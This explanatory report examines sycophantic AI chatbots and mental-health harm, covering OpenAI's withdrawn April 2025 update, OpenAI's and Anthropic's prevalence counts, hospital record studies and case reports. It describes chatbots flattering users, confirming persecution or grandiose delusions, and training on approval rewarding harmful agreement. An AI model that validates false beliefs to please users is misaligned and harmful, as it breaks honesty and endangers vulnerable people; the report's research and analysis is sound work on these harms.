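In its second account, OpenAI wrote, "We can't predict every issue." It said it tested extensively for the extreme risks it knew about, but that for subtler problems, such as changes in tone, it needed real use to learn what mattered. This is hard to dispute as a general statement, but critics reply that OpenAI had received specific warnings about this problem, some of them years earlier and some from its own staff.

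The warnings about sycophancy itself were the most precise. In 2021, a researcher described the risk of "sycophant models", which pursue human approval above everything else. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, the competitor that makes Claude, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, which developers train to predict which of several replies people will like best. The study used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. The models often scored a well-written reply that endorsed the misconception higher than an accurate one. The study gave good reason to expect that training on approval would make a chatbot agree with users, which is roughly what OpenAI says happened with HH.

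Other warnings concerned users who might be harmed. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI sold access to its language model to other companies, including Replika, an app for creating artificial friends. Many Replika users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Some colleagues shared her concern about Replika, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

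Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her own tests support this for cases where vulnerable people confide in a chatbot and get dangerous answers. OpenAI could fairly have replied that Replika sold companionship and that a general assistant might attract different users. That argument was weaker by 2024, when outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice mode told it "I'll miss you" at the end of their work.

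Østergaard's editorial of August 2023 came closest to describing the delusions. After trying the new chatbots himself, he suspected that they could be dangerous for people prone to psychosis. According to Dolan's summary, he argued that a chatbot seems alive although the user knows it is a machine, and that this tension could set off psychosis in such people, especially if the chatbot also confirms far-fetched ideas. One of his imagined patients believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot, and another that he and ChatGPT had devised a plan to save the planet. Two years later Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that ChatGPT had told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. But Østergaard had no verified cases in 2023, and he has since described his warning as a gut feeling.

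Problems in long conversations had appeared two years earlier, in the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot was based on OpenAI's technology, and in extended exchanges it made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, published after the first week, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into responses outside its "designed tone". The company thought that very long sessions could confuse the model. It also said it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was experimenting with ways for users to restart a conversation or choose its tone.

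Yet TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days* reports that 71% of users who rated Bing's AI answers in that period gave them a thumbs-up. So two years before HH, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology had combined high average approval with alarming behaviour in long conversations. OpenAI could have learned from Bing to look for trouble in long conversations, but not to expect HH's fawning agreement, because Bing had been hostile or infatuated.

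None of these warnings included an estimate of how many people would be harmed. Krueger found that the model sometimes gave dangerous answers, but she tested it with questions she had chosen, not on a sample of real users. Microsoft reported how long sessions ran before they began to go wrong, but not what share of them did. A sycophancy evaluation measures how often a model gives way to the user on a set of test questions, but converting that rate into a number of people harmed would require knowing who asks such questions and what they do with the answers.

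Estimates of the risk remained vague after the rollback. Altman wrote that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage" of users in fragile states. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this might understate the danger, because studies suggest that between 5% and 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Among 500 million users, that would be 25 to 75 million. People prone to delusions are not necessarily ill, and most of them may use a chatbot for years without harm. Altman and the professionals were describing different groups, and neither had counted the people harmed.

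OpenAI's defence is partly right. A company that held back every product for which someone had imagined a harm would release nothing, and a list of good warnings drawn up afterwards omits the warnings about harms that never happened. Nobody could have told OpenAI in April 2025 how many psychotic or suicidal users an update would affect, but it did not need that number to test for a fault that its own rules prohibited, or to search conversations for distress as it already searched them for fraud. The earlier warnings were specific enough for OpenAI to know what to count. By November 2025 the company had begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

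## Company counts of rare conversations

On 27 October 2025, six months after it withdrew the sycophantic update, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. Anthropic followed in January 2026 with a study of its own chatbot, Claude. Only the companies hold the full record of these conversations, so outsiders cannot measure how common they are or check the companies' counts.

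### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what users say in sensitive conversations and how the model should reply, and asked outside mental health experts to review them. It then estimated what share of ChatGPT's production traffic fell into each of three categories. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people and messages, based on 800 million weekly users and the mid-2025 total of 2.5 billion messages a day.

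| Category | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 250,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.25 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 750,000 |

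The same person can appear in more than one row. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* added the three groups and got nearly three million people, although OpenAI had said in a footnote that the groups overlap. The number of different people could be as low as 1.2 million if one of the larger groups contained everyone in the other two.

Reports of the figure also tend to drop the word "possible". Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that 0.07% of users "show signs of psychosis or mania". OpenAI's wording could also cover someone drafting a paranoid character for a novel or describing a brother's illness. Nor does the figure separate people whose delusions grew out of chatbot use from those who were already ill. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether AI psychosis deserves its own diagnosis, notes the same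 limit.

These are counts of users in a certain state, so a suicidal user who gets a helpline number counts the same as one who gets encouragement. To estimate the number of failures, an outsider would also need to know how often the chatbot replied badly. OpenAI said that bad replies had become 65% to 80% less frequent after its latest changes, but it did not give the rate in ordinary traffic before or after. It did give error rates for its offline evaluations, but warned that it had chosen difficult conversations and that the results do not represent average use. OpenAI's figures are compatible with 1% of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania getting a harmful reply in a given week (5,600 people), or with 10% getting one (56,000 people).

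Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised its testing of the April update, had warned about selective disclosure before these figures came out. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes him as saying that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company", and observes that the subtitle of OpenAI's announcement was about the improvement. The prevalence figures are hardly flattering, since they suggest that a million of OpenAI's customers may be planning suicide. Adler's warning applies better to what OpenAI left out, including the rate of bad replies and the accuracy of its counting.

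### How false alarms distort a small percentage

Clinicians cannot interview 800 million people, so OpenAI relies on a system that flags conversations automatically. Two measures of how well such a system works are precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that it flags.

If 0.07% of a million users, or 700 people, are psychotic or manic, the system finds 630 of them at 90% recall. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, that adds 999 people. Only 39% of the 1,629 people flagged are then real cases, and the apparent prevalence is 0.16%, more than double the true figure.

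OpenAI made the same point in a footnote, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test for that disease were 99% accurate for sick and healthy people alike, testing a million people would produce 99 correct positives and 9,999 false ones. The company said it had to accept some false positives to get useful recall. It did not publish the precision or recall of its own system, or say whether it had corrected the 0.07% for errors.

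If it had not, the true prevalence would follow from rearranging the same arithmetic:

true prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

With 0.07% of 800 million users flagged, the formula gives these results:

| False-alarm rate | True cases if recall is 90% | True cases if recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 620,000 | 1.1 million |
| 0.01% | 530,000 | 960,000 |
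| 0.05% | 180,000 | 320,000 |

The false-alarm rate cannot be above 0.07%, because false alarms alone would then produce more flags than OpenAI reported. Even with a rate below 0.07%, the real number of people could be a small fraction of 560,000 or about twice that. Half a million is a reasonable order-of-magnitude guess, but the second digit of 560,000 is not meaningful.

A small change in the detection system can also look like a change in the users. If OpenAI revised its definitions and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.01% to 0.03%, the reported prevalence would rise from 0.07% to 0.09%, or 160,000 more people, even if no one's health had changed. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods developed, and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

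The heaviest users probably trigger the most false alarms. Suppose the system checks each message separately and wrongly flags one in 100,000. Someone who sends 25 messages a week has a 0.025% chance of a false alarm that week, while someone who sends 1,000 has about a 1% chance. Phang and colleagues, who built similar classifiers for ChatGPT, acknowledged that flagging a whole conversation when any one message is flagged biases the results towards false positives in long conversations. For most of their ChatGPT data, they had the classifier judge each conversation as a whole instead. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which method it used to get the 0.07%.

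A statistician who knows the error rates can correct a total, but the correction does not help someone decide what to do about one flagged user. At 800 million users, the system in the first example would flag 1.3 million people a week, 800,000 of them wrongly, and miss 56,000 real cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

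### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

Anthropic's count comes closer to measuring failures because it covers both what the chatbot said and the user's state. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model discarded those of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intent. A larger model then rated the rest on several scales, from none to severe.

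One scale was "reality distortion potential", or how much a conversation could give the user false beliefs. A severe rating meant Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Another scale was vulnerability, where a severe rating meant the user was in an acute crisis or in danger.

The larger model flagged severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140, and severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300, or 5,000. In 0.048%, or about 720, it flagged signs that the user's beliefs had actually become distorted, such as an action taken on a false belief. At the researchers' illustrative round figure of 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 a day would have severe reality distortion potential.

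The similarity between the 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in a week, regardless of how ChatGPT replied, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude endorsed or invented something false, whether or not the user was ill.

The researchers looked for actual distortion in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so the 720 conversations that showed signs of it do not mean that nearly two-thirds of the 1,140 severe conversations did real damage. Their more detailed analysis of reality distortion drew on 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe. If those were all such cases in the sample, about one in ten showed signs of actual distortion.

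In one group of severe conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. In another, it agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. These exchanges often ran to dozens of messages, and Claude's replies included words like "CONFIRMED". Claude rarely invented claims outright. Far more often, the user proposed an idea and asked for confirmation, Claude agreed, and the user built on the answer. As a result, the distortion grew over the course of the conversation in most of the groups. Some users acted on these beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, and most of them still held the beliefs at the end.

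These conversations were common enough for a test to find. At a rate of 0.076%, a random sample of 10,000 complete conversations would contain about seven or eight.

With 1.5 million conversations, chance has little effect on the results. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for actual reality distortion runs from 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval does not cover mistakes by the model that rated the conversations, which could be much larger. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this includes any conversation that a person would call moderate and the model calls severe. About 6,000 of the 7,200 conversations are moderate. If the model had wrongly rated a tenth of a group that size as severe, the errors would make up more than half of the 1,140 conversations rated severe.

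Other errors make the counts too low. The first screening lost a little over 10% of the relevant conversations. The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, so a user who left a marriage on Claude's advice and never mentioned it in that chat would not count. For this reason, they consider their figures for actual distortion a likely lower bound. That conclusion would be safe if the model never wrongly flagged a conversation, but they acknowledge that it sometimes misclassified conversations, and they advise against treating the results as precise.

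The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and fewer than 1% of those were rated moderate or severe on any of the study's three distortion scales, which also cover moral judgements and personal decisions that users hand over to Claude. The figure was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for health. A chatbot that behaved exactly like Claude in every subject, but had only 10% of its conversations about software, could have an overall rate up to 50% higher.

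### What users rated highly

Users can also rate Claude's responses with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Sharma and colleagues applied the same scales to more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

Among cases of actual harm, approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice, such as by sending a message it wrote for them, and showed signs of regret. Approval was above average when users had taken on a false belief, which suggests that developers can learn from ratings only about harm that users have noticed.

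A developer that uses such ratings as a reward signal will therefore tend to reward the model for agreeing with people in the conversations where agreement does the most harm. Severe cases are too rare to affect training much by themselves. But milder cases, where the chatbot endorses a doubtful opinion about an ex-partner or a boss, are more common and get good ratings. The model could learn to agree from these cases and then do the same with a user who has a persecution delusion. OpenAI's account of the April update fits this pattern.

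Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer. People who enjoy long personal conversations with a chatbot may give it a thumbs-up whatever it replies. But the researchers found the same pattern within each subject area, so it does not arise only because people rate relationship advice more kindly than computer code.

Developers also rarely train directly on raw ratings, and more often use a preference model's scores as the reward. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a harmful kind of agreement or deference, generated up to 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best. If it had favoured harmful replies, it would have picked them more often when it had more replies to choose from, but the rate neither rose nor fell much. Users apparently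 favoured such replies, whereas this preference model neither favoured nor penalised them. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, which could hide a small effect.

In the same rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them, partly because it took several months. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or fewer users may have complained about simple mistakes as the models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

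### Heavy users of voice chat

OpenAI had gathered evidence on emotional use before the April update. In its March 2025 study with the MIT Media Lab, Phang and colleagues looked at Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT aloud. Every day they added the 1,000 people who had used it most to a group of "power users", whom they followed and compared with a random sample of other voice users. They used classifiers to check the conversations for 25 features, including signs of loneliness in the user and pet names from the chatbot.

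The researchers looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English. Even in this group, most people triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations.

The researchers describe this as a "disproportionate share" of emotional use, which may or may not mean most of it. An invented example shows how concentrated it could be. If everyone has equally many conversations, and nine-tenths of users show signs of dependence in 0.5% of theirs while the other tenth do in 30%, the average is about 3.5%, which matches neither group, and the top tenth accounts for 87% of the conversations showing dependence. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the loneliest tenth may not be the same people as the tenth whom ChatGPT most often called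 by a pet name.

These figures do not give a prevalence for ChatGPT as a whole, because the researchers chose power users for their extreme usage, and voice users are unusual too. In a preliminary analysis of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations.

One advantage of the study over the later counts is that it followed the same people for up to three months. Among users with at least 14 days of activity, emotional signs mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased steadily in a small minority. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the increases.

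This study included the relevant users and measured them weeks before the April release. Safety researchers at OpenAI suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and that the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm.

### Comparison with the general population

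In its October announcement, OpenAI argued that mental distress exists in every society, so some users of any sufficiently popular product will inevitably experience it. General health statistics support this. Rates vary widely between countries, but typically about 1 person in 250 has a psychotic disorder at any given time. At that rate, 3.2 million of 800 million people would have one, nearly six times the number OpenAI estimated.

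The health statistic counts people with a diagnosis, whereas OpenAI counted people whose messages in one week suggested an emergency. Many people with a psychotic disorder would not appear in OpenAI's count because they are well on treatment, or because they ask a chatbot for recipes and never mention their fears. OpenAI's category also includes mania, which occurs in people who have no psychotic disorder. OpenAI's lower figure therefore does not mean that ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy or that the chatbot protects them.

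Rates of suicidal thinking are just as hard to compare. About 5% of adults in the US government's annual survey on drug use and health report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, and roughly 1.4% report having made a plan. If ChatGPT's users made plans at that rate, and each spent five or six weeks planning, about 0.15% would be planning suicide in any given week, which matches OpenAI's figure. But nobody knows how long people spend planning on average, or what share of them would tell a chatbot about it.

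Even an accurate prevalence figure would be a poor guide to whether chatbots cause psychosis. Each year between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 3,800 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. At that rate, 800 million users would have 3,000 to 4,000 new cases every week without any effect from chatbots. If ChatGPT raised the number by 10%, there would be 16,000 to 21,000 additional cases after a year, which would be a public health disaster. But even if all of those people still showed signs every week, they would add only about 3% or 4% to a weekly count of 560,000, a change that errors in the count could easily hide.

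Lonely and frightened people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, so even a rate well above the general population's would not prove that chatbots make people ill. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to know how users were before they started using the chatbot and compare them with similar people who did not use it.

The counts also don't show what happened to users after these conversations. A user who wrote about suicide and never logged in again may have recovered, gone into hospital, died or switched to another chatbot, and the company's data would look the same in each case.

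Percentages from different kinds of study can look similar but measure different things, so comparing them can mislead. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of US hospital records, puts the prevalence of AI psychosis at 0.013% and describes this as converging with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. But the hospital figure is the share of patients whose records connected worsening psychosis with a chatbot, while OpenAI's figures cover possible psychosis or mania from any cause. Both could therefore be accurate whether they matched or differed by a factor of ten.

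### Later figures and reporting laws

More than one billion people were using ChatGPT each week by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the October 2025 rates, a billion users would include 700,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But those rates are more than a year old, and the models and users have changed since.

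Applying these figures to other companies' chatbots is riskier still. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applied the 0.15% for suicidal planning to all chatbots to estimate a monthly total. It cautions that OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from about 80% to about 60% during 2024 and 2025, so more of any such total now depends on assuming that other companies' users resemble ChatGPT's. They may not, since many of Claude's users, for example, are programmers.

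Companies have begun to share some information with outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). OpenAI and Anthropic also gave Transluce, an independent research organisation, anonymised insights into how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce used them to make its simulated users more realistic, which is useful for testing but is not an audit of the companies' counts.

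California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to show a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The law also requires operators to describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22603*).

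The number of referrals will be difficult to interpret. One person in a long crisis might receive 50, and nobody could calculate a rate because the required report does not include the number of users or conversations. A company that improved its detection would report more referrals and might look more dangerous than a competitor that missed most cases. According to Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law does not specify which methods are suitable. Two companies could therefore report very different numbers for similar users. The required report also covers only suicide, so it will not count delusions, mania or emotional reliance.

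Another California bill would stop a chatbot from replying after a credible expression of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed it in context and decided what to do, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The moderators' decisions could give operators a human check on which flags were real, which the published counts lack. But a false alarm would cut off someone who was not in crisis, and a correct flag might leave a suicidal person without a reply while waiting for a moderator.

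## Hospital records and clinical case reports

A hospital record usually includes a diagnosis and the patient's earlier history, and often an account from relatives. A chatbot company normally has none of these, but the hospital record seldom includes the conversation with the chatbot. Two teams, one in Tennessee and one in Denmark, have searched the records of large psychiatric services for patients who seemed to have been harmed by chatbot use. Other doctors have described individual patients in detail.

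### The Vanderbilt study

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). To count these patients, Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's launch, and 15 April 2026. They published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026.

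The team searched for keywords such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then kept only patients diagnosed with psychosis. *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Lishchuk, 2026) reports that this reduced more than 578,000 visits to 187, made by 73 patients. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters read the notes and divided the patients into three groups.

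| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis": chatbot use appeared to worsen symptoms | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The 28 patients in the first group were about one in 7,700 (0.013%) of everyone treated, a total that includes people treated for any mental health problem. If 5% of everyone treated had a psychotic illness, a figure assumed for illustration, the rate among those patients would be about one in 385.

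The raters judged that chatbot use had harmed 28 of the 45 patients with psychosis whose records mentioned it. Clinicians have little reason to record harmless use, so this does not mean that chatbots harm most people with psychosis who use them.

The 28 Vanderbilt patients with delusions about AI but no recorded use of it are a useful comparison. Caldwell and Ho point out in *Machine madness* (2025) that delusions often draw on whatever a society is preoccupied with, so a patient may believe that an AI controls his thoughts without ever having used one. Counting every delusion about AI as a chatbot injury would have doubled the number of cases. But some of these patients may have used chatbots and never been asked about it, so the boundary between the groups is uncertain.

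First episodes were about twice as common in the AI psychosis group as among patients with delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. If the two groups had the same underlying rate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). This result is fragile, because if one of the 17 first episodes had been a relapse, p would have been about 0.06, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The evidence for a difference from the neutral users is stronger (p = 0.006), though that group has only 17 people.

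Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, suggests another explanation, that doctors interview first-episode patients at greater length and so record more of their chatbot use. The patients in the AI psychosis group were also younger than the others, with a median age of 27.5, and younger people are more likely to use chatbots and to be having a first episode. The three groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts.

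The raters also assigned the chatbot one of four roles that the team had defined in advance. A catalyst sets off symptoms in someone who had none, an amplifier reinforces distorted ideas the person already has, a co-author develops a harmful story with the user, and an object is what the delusion is about. They classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases (64%), an object in six and a catalyst in three. Lishchuk lists the chatbot in the remaining case as a co-author, while Lee lists it as unclassified.

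Psychosis often begins gradually, with poor sleep and a vague sense that something is wrong, months before anyone diagnoses it. This can explain why the chatbot mostly amplified existing symptoms even though most of these patients were in a first episode. The gradual onset also makes it hard to tell whether a chatbot was a catalyst or an amplifier. The raters had to work out from clinicians' notes whether the first odd ideas came before the chatbot use, and nobody has clinically validated their four categories.

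### GPT-4o and the growth in users

Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers noted that this model was known for sycophancy. About 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release, so if the cases had been spread evenly, about 16 would have appeared in that period. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the excess.

However, growth in use could explain the rise in cases. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled between February and October 2025, so cases would have risen even if the risk to each user had stayed the same. Doctors were also reading about AI psychosis in the newspapers and may have begun to ask patients about it.

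A case after May 2024 may not have involved GPT-4o. Only 15 of the 28 patients' records matched the search for "ChatGPT", and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, eight months before the study ended. The updates that caused the most complaints about flattery came nearly a year after the model's release. Counts by month and by model would be more informative than a single split at May 2024, but 28 cases over 40 months are too few for a reliable monthly trend.

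### The Danish study

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched records from the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. Østergaard, a psychiatrist, had warned about chatbots and delusions in 2023. The study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, covers nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and more than ten million clinical notes written between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

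The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Smaller numbers had mania, obsessions, depression or other symptoms. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or relieving loneliness.

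Olsen and colleagues used a broader definition of harm than the Vanderbilt team. They counted a patient if the chatbot had potentially contributed to any psychiatric symptom, including by helping someone with an eating disorder count calories. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual cases, so outsiders cannot check their judgements.

Some of these harms come from replies that are each reasonable on their own. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes one case in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*. A colleague's patient who worries about her health asks ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day. Each time, it tells her that the ache sounds normal and which symptoms would need a doctor. Repeated reassurance can make anxiety worse, but an evaluation that scores each reply separately would pass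 all of them.

The Danish records included many minors, unlike the public data on ChatGPT use. At least a quarter of the patients were 17 or younger, but at least three-quarters of those who may have been harmed were 22 or older. Minors may have come to less harm, or their doctors may have asked about chatbots less often.

Notes mentioning possible harm became more common over time, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. In NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. He also believes the study found only "the tip of the iceberg".

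He is probably right that many cases are missing. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys of the general public and of chatbot users in which roughly 25% to 50% used chatbots for mental health. The Danish notes mentioned a chatbot for only 0.23% of patients. If a quarter of the patients had used one for this purpose, the notes recorded fewer than one in 100 of them. But the number of recorded harms cannot simply be multiplied by 100, because clinicians are more likely to write down chatbot use that has alarmed a patient's family than use that has caused no trouble.

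### Why the rates cannot be compared

The Danish result, 38 in nearly 54,000, is 0.07%, which is coincidentally the same percentage that OpenAI gave for weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

| Source | People in the total | Period | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Mental health patients | 40 months | Psychosis that a chatbot appeared to worsen | 0.013% |
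| Olsen and colleagues | Psychiatric patients | 33 months | Any psychiatric symptom to which a chatbot may have contributed | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users | One week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, from any cause | 0.07% |

The hospital patients and OpenAI's users were different populations, since many of the patients had never used a chatbot and many of the users had never seen a psychiatrist. OpenAI's automated system also searched what people typed for warning signs, whereas the hospital teams could find only what a patient or relative had mentioned and a clinician had written down.

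Percentages from hospital records depend heavily on which total is used. The 38 Danish patients are 30% of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot, 0.07% of all patients and 0.003% of the region's residents. None of these figures measures the risk to a chatbot user, because nobody counted the users.

Even the two hospital rates are hard to compare. The 11 Danish patients with delusions make up 0.02% of the total, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%, but the Danish team did not search for "AI" and stopped ten months earlier.

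The hospital figures help explain why psychiatrists disagree about how serious the problem is. Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis, but it never came. Lee notes that Iris Sommer, who was not involved in the Vanderbilt study, was surprised by how few cases it found. At Vanderbilt's rate, a psychiatrist who treated 500 patients over those 40 months would have had a 6% chance of seeing at least one case, so most psychiatrists would see none even if there were many thousands of cases worldwide.

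### What single cases add

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis or mania. She worked with language models, which suggests that technical knowledge offers little protection. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and after several sleepless days of heavy chatbot use she became convinced that he had left behind a digital version of himself. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) quotes some of the replies. ChatGPT told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". It also warned her that a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible, and a reviewer who saw only that warning would have approved it.

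The woman had other risk factors, including lack of sleep, prescribed stimulants and a tendency towards magical thinking. According to a MedPage Today article reposted by Awesome Capital (2025), she was readmitted months after her discharge with delusions that had again developed while she was using ChatGPT, although she found the newer version "much harder to manipulate". Her relapse suggests that the older model's sycophancy was not the whole explanation, but a person who has had one psychotic episode is at high risk of another whether or not they use a chatbot.

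In other patients, drugs are an obvious alternative cause. Caldwell and Ho's patient had a substance-induced psychosis at the same time. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors thought the chatbot had affected how the patient behaved and engaged with treatment, but did not consider it the primary cause.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a case with fewer alternative explanations. A team based in Denmark treated a man in his twenties and found no personal or family history of mental illness, no drug use and no sign of physical disease. He had begun using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then for self-development and deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania with delusions of grandeur (false beliefs about his own importance)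 and of reference (believing that unrelated events were about him).

He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement. He also believed he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward, where doctors gave him sedatives against his will. The symptoms faded gradually after he left, and seven months later he was well and working full-time.

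The case is strong evidence that someone with no known risk factors can become severely ill during heavy chatbot use, and that the chatbot may keep agreeing with them throughout. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the mania. Mania commonly begins in early adulthood, sometimes in people with no affected relatives, and a student finishing a thesis may well be sleeping badly. Recovery doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause, because manic episodes usually end. Another episode years later, without a chatbot, would suggest an underlying bipolar disorder, and seven months is too short to rule that out.

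His illness also took eight weeks to develop. A developer could have included him in a two-week trial before release, counted harms correctly, and still seen nothing wrong.

### Symptom, trigger or amplifier

Sarma, who also worked on the case of the bereaved woman, sees three possible relationships between heavy chatbot use and psychosis. First, heavy use may be a symptom. One of his patients takes many showers when becoming manic, but the showers do not cause the mania. Second, chatbots may trigger psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Third, they may hasten or worsen an illness that would have developed anyway.

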